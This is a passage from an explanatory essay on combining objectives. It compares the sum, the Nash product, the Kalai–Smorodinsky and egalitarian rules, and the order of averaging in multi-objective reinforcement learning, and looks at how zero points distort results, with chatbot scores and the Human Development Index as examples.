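The sum and the minimum now select different chatbots, even though the chatbots themselves haven't changed. In a power mean with exponent p, doubling all the values of one objective has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying that objective's weight by 2ᵖ. This factor is 1 only when p = 0, so the geometric mean is the only power mean with a finite exponent whose choice never depends on the units. For any other exponent, whoever picks the units also picks a weight, perhaps without noticing. Fan and colleagues count scale invariance as a practical advantage of the product, because designers don't have to tune the relative sizes of the rewards.

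### What the rival solutions change

Nash's solution can make someone worse off when the options improve. Suppose an employer and a union can reach gains of (0, 100), (75, 75) or (100, 0), with the employer's gain listed first, or any mixture of these. The solution is (75, 75). A new production method then makes (100, 70) possible, along with any mixture of it and the old options. Whatever the employer's gain, the union can now get at least as much as before. But Nash's solution moves to (100, 70), because the product of the gains is 7,000 there and only 5,625 at (75, 75), so the union's gain falls from 75 to 70.

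In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule that avoids this. A person's aspiration is the most they could gain from any agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The rule gives both people the same fraction of their aspirations and makes this fraction as large as possible. In the example both aspirations are 100, and the new method raises each side's gain from 75 to about 77. The rule keeps Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a person never loses when the set of options grows and the other person's aspiration stays the same.

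The proof, as Kıbrıs presents it, resembles Nash's but starts with a smaller set of options and enlarges it. Rescaling both aspirations to 1 makes the rule select a point (k, k). If people can always discard part of a gain, the full set of options contains a smaller, symmetric set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the solution for the smaller set is (k, k). Enlarging it to the full set leaves the aspirations at 1, so neither person may end up with less than k. Because (k, k) is Pareto-optimal in the full set, neither can get more without the other getting less, so the solution is still (k, k).

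The drawback of this rule is that adding an option nobody would select can change the outcome. Measured from zero, the best scores among A, B and C are 12 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. Version B achieves at least 67 per cent of both, so the rule selects B. Adding a version D that answers everything and scores (50, 0) lowers B's helpfulness to 16 per cent of the new maximum. C reaches 24 per cent of the maximum for helpfulness and 20 per cent for harmlessness, so the rule switches to C. The product rule still selects B, because D's product is zero.

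The egalitarian solution, which Kıbrıs credits to Kalai (1977), gives everyone the same gain and makes it as large as possible, so it maximises the minimum gain. It satisfies strong monotonicity, so nobody loses when the set of options grows. It is not scale invariant, so rescaling one person's utilities can change the outcome, but adding the same amount to a person's utilities and disagreement point does not. It may also select an option that is only weakly Pareto-optimal.

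Kıbrıs uses an example to compare the rules. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1, where the Union's gain is 1 − t and the candidate's is t. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all select t = 1/2. If an analyst doubles the numbers for the Union's gain, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select 1/2, but the egalitarian rule selects 2/3, because it equates 2(1 − t) with t. The sum of the two gains was originally the same for every tariff, but it is now highest at t = 0.

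| Rule | Same choice if one party's gains are rescaled | Same choice if unselected options are removed | Nobody loses when options are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | Yes | No |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Only if the aspirations stay the same |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |

Nash's theorem implies that no symmetric, Pareto-optimal rule can have all three properties, because only the product rule has the first two and it lacks the third. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the choice between rules to a disagreement about what utilities are. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules treat the size of a utility as meaningless, whereas the egalitarian and utilitarian rules treat it as something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

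### Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum

A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi leads back to the weighted sum. It assumes that every person ranks gambles by expected utility, that the group also does so, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. The last assumption means that the group's value W depends only on the list of individual utilities. Take two prospects with lists u and v, and a gamble that yields the first with probability q and the second otherwise. Each person values the gamble at the average of its outcomes, and so does the group, which gives

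W(qu + (1 − q)v) = qW(u) + (1 − q)W(v).

A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the group also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive. The theorem does not determine the weights, and because utility units are arbitrary, a weight has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

The Nash product does not fit these assumptions, because it can rate a coin toss between two outcomes above either outcome. Nash's solution still maximises a weighted sum over the options at hand, with each party's weight equal to 1 divided by its gain. For version B the weights are 1/8 for helpfulness and 1/4 for harmlessness, so A scores 1.875, B 2 and C 1.75. These weights depend on which options are available, whereas the weights in Harsanyi's theorem stay the same in every decision. A designer who wants an extra point of harmlessness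 to always be worth the same amount of helpfulness therefore has a reason to prefer the sum with fixed weights.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that a fixed weighted sum fails when the parties hold different beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob share a farm machine for one day. Ann is 90 per cent sure of rain, and Bob is 90 per cent sure of dry weather. An equal split gives each of them half a day. If Ann instead gets the machine when it rains and Bob gets it when it is dry, each expects 0.9 of a day, so both prefer this plan. An equally weighted sum that uses a single forecast rates the two plans the same, since the machine works one day in total under both. With unequal weights, the sum is highest when the person with the larger weight gets the whole day.

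Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs and, over time, shift priority towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. This objection is serious when two owners share one machine, but it matters less for two objectives, because a designer normally uses a single model of the world to predict both.

### When the parties are objectives

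Fan and colleagues note that the components of a reward can stand for different people or for different criteria, such as cost and time. The proofs hold in both cases, but some of the reasons for accepting the axioms apply only when the components stand for people.

When two people bargain, the zero for each is what they would have if they failed to agree, which is a matter of fact. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no such fallback, so somebody has to choose their zeros, and this choice can determine which version wins. With both zeros at 0, B has the highest product. If the company instead measures gains from its current chatbot, which scores (1, 3), A gains 4 and 2 while B gains 7 and 1. A then wins by 8 to 7, and C is ruled out because it is less harmless than the current chatbot. If both zeros are set far below 0, C wins, as it did earlier when 100 points were added to every score.

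In a negotiation, either side can refuse, so no agreement leaves anyone below the disagreement point. When a designer combines objectives, there are no parties who can refuse, so the same limit applies only if the designer decides that no objective may fall below its zero point. This is a threshold rule, and the designer needs a reason for each threshold.

When the bargainers are people, another argument supports Nash's solution without using the axioms. Kıbrıs describes a game by Rubinstein in which two players take turns proposing how to divide something. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved that as the players become more patient, the outcome approaches Nash's solution. This supports the solution as a prediction of what patient negotiators will do. The argument does not apply to objectives, because they do not make offers or lose anything by waiting.

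Symmetry is harder to justify for objectives than for people, because objectives have no counterpart to equal bargaining skill or to the moral idea that everyone counts equally. The number of objectives also depends on how the designer divides them up. If the company splits harmlessness into three measures that always agree, the product becomes helpfulness times harmlessness cubed. A then scores 625 and B scores 512, so the choice moves from B to A even though the company has learned nothing new. The company can undo this change by giving each of the three measures a weight of one third, but only if it notices the overlap. Exact duplicates do not affect the minimum.

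The case for scale invariance is strong for two reward models whose scores have arbitrary units, but weak for a hospital that has already decided how many minutes of waiting saved are worth one complication avoided, because the product would ignore that decision. Independence of irrelevant alternatives seems to carry over from players to objectives better than symmetry does. *Weak Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (2025) proposes a weaker version of the axiom for cases where a solution should reflect the players' bargaining power, but accepts that the criticism of the original loses its force if a welfare function is given from outside. A designer who has decided what the objectives are worth has supplied such a function.

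All the rules in this section also assume that only the numbers matter. As Kıbrıs points out, two negotiations with the same set of gains and the same disagreement point have the same solution, however different they are in substance. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) restates Nash's axioms in terms of goods and lotteries over them, and recovers the uniqueness result only by adding the condition that preferences about unavailable alternatives do not affect the solution. When the rules are applied to objectives, a fall from 2 to 1 counts the same whether the scale measures spelling mistakes or injuries, unless the designer has built the difference into the scale or the weights.

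With a single objective, changing the unit, moving the zero or listing the objective twice never changes which option scores highest. With several objectives, each of these changes can alter the choice, even if every measurement is exact and nobody optimises hard. These failures are therefore specification errors that arise only when objectives are combined.

### Geometric rationality

In the post series *Geometric Rationality*, Scott Garrabrant (2022) argues for wider use of the geometric mean. The series groups together techniques that tend to maximise the geometric mean of natural features of the world or the self. These include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, in which a bettor chooses stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth.

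Garrabrant's argument for Nash bargaining starts from what the alternatives require. Maximising the sum of utilities requires a common unit and a weight for each person, while maximising the minimum requires a common unit and a zero for each person. The unit is the hardest of these to justify, and a bad choice can give one person nearly everything. Under the sum, this is a person whose utilities are on an enormous scale; under the minimum, it is a person whose utilities are on a tiny scale, because that person always appears to be the worst off. He shows that if the weights and zeros are given, and mixtures are allowed, some choice of units makes both rules select the same option, which is Nash's solution.

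With equal weights, this follows from the proof above. After the rescaling in step 1, no point has gains that add up to more than 2, so (1, 1) maximises the sum. It also maximises the minimum, because two gains above 1 would add up to more than 2. The idea of combining the two aims is older than Garrabrant's posts. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, distinguished comparisons of utility used to find the largest total from those used to find a fair division.

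Rachmilevitch (2023) also concludes that Nash's solution always lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones on the Pareto front. If the candidate's gain in the tariff example is √t instead of t, the sum is highest at a tariff of 0.25, the product at 0.33 and the minimum at about 0.38. The product is therefore a reasonable compromise for someone who trusts the units and is undecided between the other two rules.

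The agreement between the sum and the minimum is weaker support than it appears, because it holds only in units chosen to produce it, and those units change with the available options. Someone who has independent grounds for comparing two people's gains has no reason to switch to Garrabrant's units. His argument also takes the zeros as given, which is reasonable for money, which has a natural zero, but less so for utilities or reward-model scores. Another drawback is that his approach violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms for choosing between gambles, which underlie Harsanyi's theorem. Garrabrant acknowledges this in the title of one post, "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational".

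### Bargaining between moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored treating the theories as parties to a bargain. The probability the person assigns to each theory, called their credence in it, can serve as that theory's bargaining power.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in one theory and 0.1 in another. The first theory assigns option X a gain of 10 and option Y a gain of 1, and the second assigns X a gain of 1 and Y a gain of 1,000. The weighted sum is 9.1 for X and 100.9 for Y, so the less credible theory determines the result because its numbers are larger. The weighted product is 10^0.9, or about 7.9, for X and 1,000^0.1, or about 2, for Y. For Y to win, the second theory would have to assign it a gain more than a billion times as large as X's. Multiplying all of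 one theory's gains by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking by weighted product, which helps because rival moral theories have no obvious common unit.

Scale invariance can also count against the approach, because if there is a common unit and far more is at stake according to the second theory, a scale-invariant rule ignores that important fact. The approach also needs a disagreement point, but when one person is weighing both theories, no actual breakdown of negotiations can supply one. One candidate is to follow the more credible theory whenever the two conflict. The fallback would then already give that theory everything it could gain from an agreement, so no bargain could improve on it. Another is to pick which theory to follow at random, with probabilities equal to their credences, which leaves both with something to gain if compromise is possible. Choosing between these fallbacks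 is itself a judgement about how to act under moral uncertainty, which Nash's axioms do not settle.

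## Averaging before or after combining

Nash's bargaining model allows the two sides to choose a lottery between agreements, and a chatbot's behaviour also varies between conversations. Scoring such a mixture requires averaging, and under a non-linear rule the score depends on whether the averaging happens before or after the objectives are combined. Suppose a chatbot's answers are equally likely to score (10, 1) or (1, 10) for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rule multiplies the two scores. Multiplying the scores for each answer and then averaging gives 10, while averaging each objective first and then multiplying gives 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25.

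### The two orders

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has one name for averaging before combining and another for averaging after. In the notation used here, R is the list of returns, which are the total rewards a system earns on each objective in one episode, such as a conversation or a course of treatment. The aggregation rule is u, and E is the average over episodes.

- The scalarised expected return, u(E[R]), averages first and combines afterwards.
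- The expected scalarised return, E[u(R)], combines first and averages afterwards.

For a weighted sum, averaging before or after combining gives the same score. For the geometric mean and other concave rules, combining first gives an equal or lower score, by Jensen's inequality.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends averaging first when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and combining first when each episode serves a different person. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) contrast a company that processes many videos a day, and so cares about average power use and delay, with a patient who has a treatment only once. They also describe a third option, applying the rule at every time step and adding up the results. This suits a car's collisions, because injuries get disproportionately worse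 with the force of an impact, and many light bumps aren't as bad as one severe crash. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), most work in the field averages first, while the literature on multi-objective games mostly combines first.

Rules that have agreed so far can also disagree when combining comes first. The product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank outcomes identically when there is no uncertainty, and they still agree on lotteries if the averaging comes first. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed (4, 4) and an even lottery between (1, 1) and (9, 9), and combining comes first. The lottery's average product is 41, against 16, and its average geometric mean is 5, against 4, so it wins under both rules. It loses under the sum of logarithms, where its average score equals that of a guaranteed (3, 3). A designer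 who combines first therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, as well as how to trade one objective for another.

### How a good average can hide neglect

Averaging each objective across cases before combining the objectives can hide bad individual outcomes. The *Survey* describes a treatment policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next patient little relief with mild side effects. The averages may look excellent, although the policy serves every patient badly.

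The loophole exists because the non-linear rule protects only the averages. Nash's solution maximises a weighted sum in which each weight is 1 divided by the gain, and *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same weights for sequential decisions, with averages in place of gains. At the optimum, a system therefore handles each case as if it were maximising that weighted sum. At averages of (5.5, 5.5) the weights are equal, so each extreme answer beats a moderate (4, 4) by 11 to 8. If the cases differ, the system will neglect harmlessness wherever it reduces helpfulness the most, and those may be the conversations where harmlessness matters most.

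Suppose the company's true goal is a balanced answer in every conversation. Replacing moderate answers with an even mix of extremes raises the overall score from 16 to 30.25, while the product in each conversation falls from 16 to 10. A single objective cannot produce this Goodhart failure in the same form, because the average of one quantity never exceeds its highest value. Here the overall score is about three times the product in any single conversation.

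Combining first closes the loophole, since the mix then scores 10 and the moderate answer 16. But it doesn't reward taking turns. Suppose two neighbours share a parking space, and each night the one who gets it gains 10 and the other gains 1. Alternating scores the same as giving one neighbour the space every night. If one neighbour gains 10.1 from the space instead of 10, always giving it to them scores highest. If two nights count as one episode, alternating gives (11.1, 11), a product of about 122, while favouring that neighbour gives (20.2, 2), a product of about 40. So a designer who combines first must also choose the period over which one turn can make up for another.

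Fan and colleagues combine the objectives before averaging, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for averaging first in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They claim that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is non-linear, and that one must optimise the welfare of the expected returns instead. Non-linearity explains why the two orders differ, but it doesn't show which is right. The disagreement is over whether fairness requires balanced returns within each episode or only balanced expected returns.

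Mertens and colleagues tested both orders in a simulation. Three employees of differing skill take turns at three tasks that expose them to toxins. The score adds up three S-shaped functions, one per employee, each falling from 1 to 0 as that employee's monthly dose passes a limit of 400. The system that combined first learned to rotate the employees and kept all three near the limit. The system that averaged first kept two employees below the limit but let the least experienced exceed it.

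However, the published formula gives three employees at the limit a total score of only 1.5, while two safe employees and one sacrificed score nearly 2 under either order. The rotation therefore probably arose because training failed to find the best policy, since each order had its own learning algorithm and only three training runs. Another system multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run scores, and it gave the least experienced employee even more of the dangerous work. Multiplying the scores balanced the timescales, but each score was still a sum over employees, so the rule did not protect individuals.

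*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) proposes one objective that uses both orders, G(E[F(R)]). F applies one or more non-linear scores to each episode, and G combines their averages. For example, two doctors could each score every treatment by their own rule, and the hospital could multiply the doctors' average scores. F can penalise a lopsided treatment even if the next one offsets it, and G discourages a policy that scores well with only one doctor.

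### Preferring a lottery to each of its outcomes

Averaging first can give a lottery a higher score than any of its possible outcomes, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if A is at least as good as B, then an even lottery between A and any C is at least as good as an even lottery between B and C (and likewise for other probabilities). Let A be (10, 1) and B be (1, 10), which are equally good because they have the same product, and let C also be B. An even lottery between A and B must then be as good as one between B and B, which is just B. But the product of the averages is 30.25 for the lottery and 10 for B.

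Critics object that such preferences are dynamically inconsistent. Suppose the toss yields (10, 1). That outcome is worth 10, and another toss would be worth more, so the agent wants to toss again, even at some loss on both objectives. If each extra toss takes half a point off both, the next one offers (9.5, 0.5) or (0.5, 9.5), which average to (5, 5) and give a product of 25. After that toss and one more, the agent holds (9, 0) or (0, 9), and the product is zero.

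The economist Mark Machina answered this kind of objection in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself, but once the coin has landed she does not toss again, because the loser has had a fair chance. In the numerical example, an agent that judges whole plans from the start would also stop after one toss, because a second would lower the averages from (5.5, 5.5) to (5, 5), whereas an agent that judges only its present situation would keep tossing. However, judging whole plans makes the agent's choices depend on outcomes that can no longer happen.

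The case for valuing the toss itself goes back to Peter Diamond's 1967 reply to Harsanyi. Suppose that either of two people could receive a benefit. An equally weighted sum gives the same score whether the first person receives it outright or a coin toss decides who does. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a chance. He accepted the independence axiom for an individual's choices but rejected it for society's.

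Harsanyi's theorem implies that every non-linear rule must break one of the theorem's assumptions. Averaging first breaks independence, while combining first satisfies it but can rank an option lower even when everyone prefers it. If the two scores are two people's utilities, both people prefer an even lottery between (10, 1) and (1, 10), worth 5.5 to each, to a certain (4, 4), but the average product is 10 for the lottery and 16 for (4, 4). In Nash's solution, each person's utility for a gamble is already an average, so the averaging comes before the multiplying, and his axioms don't support the reverse order.

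Some critics accept the coin toss but deny that it expresses a preference. They argue that it is a procedure, which a family or a parliament may adopt to settle a dispute without favouritism, and that procedures need not obey axioms for rational preference. This is a sensible account of what the mother does, but it helps the designer of an optimiser less, because the score determines which lotteries the system selects, whether the designer calls it a preference or a procedure.

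Diamond's argument also requires a person who benefits from having a chance. Helpfulness and harmlessness are not people, so neither can benefit from a fair draw between them. When the objectives don't represent the interests of different people, the case for averaging first has to rest on quantities that accumulate, such as a company's electricity use.

### Optimising Nash welfare over time

If the designer combines first, the system may need to remember past rewards, like the assistant that buys desserts for a household. Kim and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The second has the highest product, 16. But if the system has already earned (2, 0), the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so the third is best. Averaging first doesn't require remembering past rewards, but it may require deliberate randomness.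 Without the earlier reward, the best policy chooses the first and third outcomes half the time each, which gives an average of (5, 5) and a product of 25.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the value of what follows. The *Practical Guide* explains that a non-linear rule applied to the total does not split this way. The usual remedy is to add the rewards collected so far to the system's description of its situation. Kim and colleagues then reward each step by the increase it causes in the combined score. These increases add up to the final score, so an ordinary single-objective algorithm can maximise it.

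Fan and colleagues show how much memory can matter. In their example, one of n users, chosen at random, first gets a reward of 1. The system then gives 1 to every user except one, whom it chooses. A system that keeps a record of who has been served leaves out the user who already has a reward, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. A system that uses only the present state leaves out the right user with probability 1/n. Any other choice leaves one user with 0, which makes the geometric mean 0, so its expected value is 1/n, or 0.1 for ten users.

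The problem is hard to compute even with memory. Fan and colleagues prove this by turning the division of indivisible goods into a sequential task, in which each state presents an item and each action gives it to someone. The best policy then gives the best division, which is already known to be hard to find. Nothing in the task is random, so the difficulty comes from the items being indivisible. Averaging first avoids this difficulty, because a lottery can divide the chance of receiving an item among several people.

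*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) gives an algorithm that provably comes close to the optimum when the rule is smooth and the number of objectives is fixed. The algorithm tracks the time and the rewards so far. This is consistent with the hardness result, which covers problems in which the number of people can grow.

Fan and colleagues' method, Welfare Q-Learning, is simpler but has weaker guarantees. It keeps a table of the expected future rewards on every objective for each action in each state. It then picks the action whose expected future rewards, together with past rewards, give the highest welfare. The estimates assume that later choices will ignore the past, so the result may not be optimal.

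Fan and colleagues state that the table always converges, but their proof relies on a lemma that fails when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose one table lists the future rewards of two actions as (10, 1) and (1, 10.1), and another lists them as (10.1, 1) and (1, 10). Corresponding entries differ by at most 0.1, yet the first table leads to (1, 10.1) and the second to (10.1, 1). An update can therefore push the two tables apart, which contradicts the lemma that updates always bring them closer. The algorithm may still converge in many settings, but the published proof does not establish convergence.

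In two small simulated worlds, Welfare Q-Learning achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum, alternating between single-objective policies, and a version of itself that used the same table without memory. In the taxi world, where the system carries passengers on several routes, alternating came close, but only after a search for the best switching interval. In the other world, where the system gathers gold, gems and swords, the weighted sum neglected swords. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. Welfare Q-Learning collected roughly the same mixture at both sword values, as scale invariance predicts. It learned more slowly as the number of objectives grew.

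More recent methods use neural networks instead of a table. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single network to cover many weightings of the objectives, and finds that adding past rewards to its input and allowing random choices both improve fairness. Siddique and colleagues leave a trained policy unchanged and adjust its action probabilities with a second network that accounts for past rewards. This avoids retraining the policy, but it works only if the system can observe each objective's reward separately while in use.

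## What happens when an objective is at or near zero

The product and the sum of logarithms work well only while every objective stays well above zero, whether averaging happens before or after the objectives are combined. Near zero, a tiny change in one objective can outweigh a large change in another. If any objective is exactly zero, the product is zero however good or bad the others are, and if any is negative, the product can rise as outcomes get worse. A single objective has none of these problems, because the logarithm of a positive quantity ranks outcomes in the same order as the quantity does.

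### Four failures at the boundary

On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 10. Suppose one chatbot scores 100 for helpfulness and 0.001 for harmlessness, and another scores 11 and 0.01. The second has the higher product, 0.11 against 0.1, so a gain of 0.009 in harmlessness outweighs a loss of 89 in helpfulness. Such a trade could be right if the small number were the share of patients who survive an operation, because the change would mean ten survivors in a thousand instead of one. If the small number is a rating out of 100 from judges who can't tell 0.001 from 0.01, the change means nothing, but it raises the product by the same factor.

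If any objective is exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the other values are. A chatbot that refuses every request might score 0 for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness, while one that is both useless and harmful scores 0 for each. Both products are zero, although the first chatbot is better on one objective and no worse on the other. Maximising the product therefore guarantees a Pareto-optimal choice only if at least one option has positive values on every objective. Sometimes no option does. If three people are to share two indivisible gifts, every allocation leaves somebody with nothing, so the product rates every allocation the same as throwing both gifts away. One solution is to first maximise the number of people who get something, and then maximise the product of those people's gains.

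Zeros lower the score more when the objectives are combined before averaging. Fan and colleagues give the example of a policy that yields (1, 0) in half of episodes and (0, 1) in the other half. Every episode has a product of zero, so the policy scores no better than one that never gives either user anything. Averaging logarithms penalises zeros even more, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any chance of a zero, however small, makes the average minus infinity, so a chatbot that fails completely in one conversation out of a million gets the same score as one that fails in all of them.

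Flatness can also stall training. From (0, 100), a small rise in helpfulness would still raise the product, so an optimiser that can make such a small rise has a direction to follow. From (0, 0) it has none, because changing either objective alone leaves the product at zero. With three or more objectives, two zeros are enough to cause this. An algorithm that learns by trying out answers and comparing their scores can get stuck with only one zero per answer, because if every answer it tries has a zero somewhere, all the scores are equal and it can't learn from comparing them.

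Negative values cause a different problem, because two of them multiply to a positive number. Scores of (−3, −4) have a product of 12, which is higher than the 10 from (2, 5), and making both scores worse, to (−4, −5), raises the product to 20. One negative value is enough to mislead an optimiser. If helpfulness is 10 and the other score is −1, cutting helpfulness to 5 raises the product from −10 to −5. Reward models' scores may well be negative, so two bad scores can raise a reward like the geometric mean that Williams tested, unless the developer first makes all the scores positive. Setting negative scores to zero stops two bad scores from producing a positive product, but it brings back the flatness, since a slightly bad answer and a terrible one then get the same score.

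The last failure occurs when one objective is very large. The logarithm has no upper bound, so a tenfold gain on one objective always offsets a tenfold loss on another. The pairs (10, 10), (100, 1), (1,000, 0.1) and (1,000,000, 0.0001) all have a product of 100. The product protects the weakest objective only when the stronger ones cannot keep growing, though people often choose it for that protection. If both scores stop at 100, an option has to keep its weaker score above 1 to beat (10, 10). Without such a limit, a large enough gain can offset any loss except a fall to zero. Power means with negative exponents are stricter. The equally weighted harmonic mean of two positive values, for instance, is always less than twice the lower one, however large the higher one becomes.

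### The zero point as a hidden weight

One response is to count gains from a level low enough to make every value positive, but which version has the highest product depends on that level, as we saw with chatbot versions A (5, 5), B (8, 4) and C (12, 1). We can see how by still measuring helpfulness from 0 and changing only the level from which we measure harmlessness.

| Zero for harmlessness | Product for A | Product for B | Product for C | Product selects | Sum selects |
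|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 12 × (−2) = −24 | A | C |
| 0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 12 × 1 = 12 | B | C |
| −10 | 5 × 15 = 75 | 8 × 14 = 112 | 12 × 11 = 132 | C | C |

Moving the zero changes every option's sum by the same amount, so the sum selects C wherever the zero is. The product selects C until the zero rises past −5, then B until it rises past about 2.3, and then A.

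The switches happen because moving a zero point changes the exchange rate between the objectives. With zeros at z₁ and z₂, one more point of harmlessness offsets a loss of (x₁ − z₁)/(x₂ − z₂) points of helpfulness in the product. At version B this rate is 8 when the zero for harmlessness is 3, 2 when it is 0, and about 0.57 when it is −10. Changing a weight would also change the rate, but a weight is visible in the formula, while a zero point looks like a technical detail of the scale.

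For zeros that lie far below the data, the resemblance to a weight becomes exact. If the zeros are K₁ and K₂ points below 0, the product is

(x₁ + K₁)(x₂ + K₂) = K₁K₂ + K₂x₁ + K₁x₂ + x₁x₂.

The term K₁K₂ is the same for every option, and when both constants are large, the last term is negligible next to the middle two. That leaves a weighted sum, with weight K₂ on helpfulness and K₁ on harmlessness, so an objective counts for less the further its zero lies below the data.

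This makes scale invariance less appealing, because a careless choice of zero can do as much harm as a careless choice of units. When the objectives belong to people, they also have reason to dispute where the zero is set, since anyone who can move it may do so deliberately to their own advantage.

### Adding a constant inside the logarithm

The usual repair is to replace log x with log(x + e), where e is a small positive number, so that the result is finite at x = 0. This is the same as moving the zero point from 0 to −e, which makes e a hidden weight as well. Raising x from 0 to 1 adds

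log(1 + e) − log e = log(1 + 1/e)

to the score. Multiplying another objective by 1 + 1/e adds the same amount, provided that objective is so large that adding e to it makes no difference.

| e | Raising x from 0 to 1 counts as much as multiplying a large objective by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 101 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,001 |

A programmer who adds e only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero will probably pick a very small number, assuming it will change little. That is true for options well away from zero, but for options at zero, a smaller e has a larger effect. For example, if e is 1, (0, 100) beats (1, 20) by 101 to 42. If e is 0.01, it loses by about 1 to 20. The choice flips at an e of about 0.25. If e is a millionth, raising the first objective from 0 to 1 would justify letting the other fall from 100 to about 0.0001.

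It is better to choose e by looking at how the formula behaves when x is well below or well above it. When x is much smaller than e, log(x + e) is approximately log e + x/e, a straight line, so each extra point adds the same amount to the score. When x is much larger than e, the formula is practically log x, so equal percentage increases add the same amount. The value of e therefore sets the level at which the score shifts from depending on point gains to depending on percentage gains. If judges cannot reliably distinguish ratings less than a point apart, an e of about 1 is defensible and an e of a millionth is not. If e is far larger than any value in the data, the rule is close to a plain sum.

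Adding e to x removes scale invariance, because expressing x in units a hundred times larger while keeping the same e has the same effect as multiplying e by 100. It also fails when x drops to −e or below, so it doesn't help with reward-model scores that have no lower limit. For those, a designer can switch from the logarithm to another function below some threshold.

### The Human Development Index

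The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes to compare countries, shows these problems in real data. It has three components: health, measured by life expectancy, education, measured by years of schooling, and the logarithm of national income per person. Each component equals

(actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

so each has an explicit zero point. Before 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three components, and since 2010 it has been their geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, quotes UNDP's reasons. It wanted to end "perfect substitutability across dimensions", and it argued that changes in any dimension should not go unnoticed.

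Anand replies that the geometric mean is the one that can let changes go unnoticed. If the components are 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and 0 for income, the arithmetic mean is 0.3 and the geometric mean is 0. If health then improves to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.4 but the geometric mean stays at 0.

Zimbabwe came very close to this situation. UNDP set the minimum income at $163 per person, adjusted for price differences, which was Zimbabwe's income in 2008. For that year the formula gives Zimbabwe an index of zero, however long its people lived. In the 2010 index its income was $176, which made the income component about 0.01 and the index 0.14, the lowest in the world. The Democratic Republic of Congo was next with 0.24.

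In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) calculated that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to draw level through better health alone. The index is the geometric mean of three components, so raising it from 0.14 to 0.24 through one component means multiplying that component by (0.24/0.14)³, or about 5. By the same formula, raising income from $176 to about $240 would have been enough. An extra $64 a year therefore counted as much as more than a century of additional life, because the income component was close to zero.

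The exchange rate makes the same point for small changes. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* defines it as the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. With a minimum life expectancy of 20 years, the geometric mean gives

income × ln(income / minimum income) / (life expectancy − 20).

Zimbabwe's life expectancy at the time was about 47 years, so the implied value of a year of life was about 50 cents of annual income per person. An arithmetic mean with the same minimum and maximum values would have put it at about $18. Both figures are very low, partly because both versions of the index use the logarithm of income, which makes an extra dollar count for more in a poor country. According to VoxEU, critics had complained about the low value of longevity in poor countries long before 2010, and the new formula lowered it further.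 Ravallion adds that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic return.

Such extreme figures arise when a component is at or near zero. The choice of mean hardly matters for a country like Benin, which had a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 in 2023. With UNDP's present minimums and maximums, the implied value of a year of life there is about $340 under the geometric mean and $390 under the arithmetic mean. Benin's index is 0.515, and an arithmetic mean of the same components would be 0.525.

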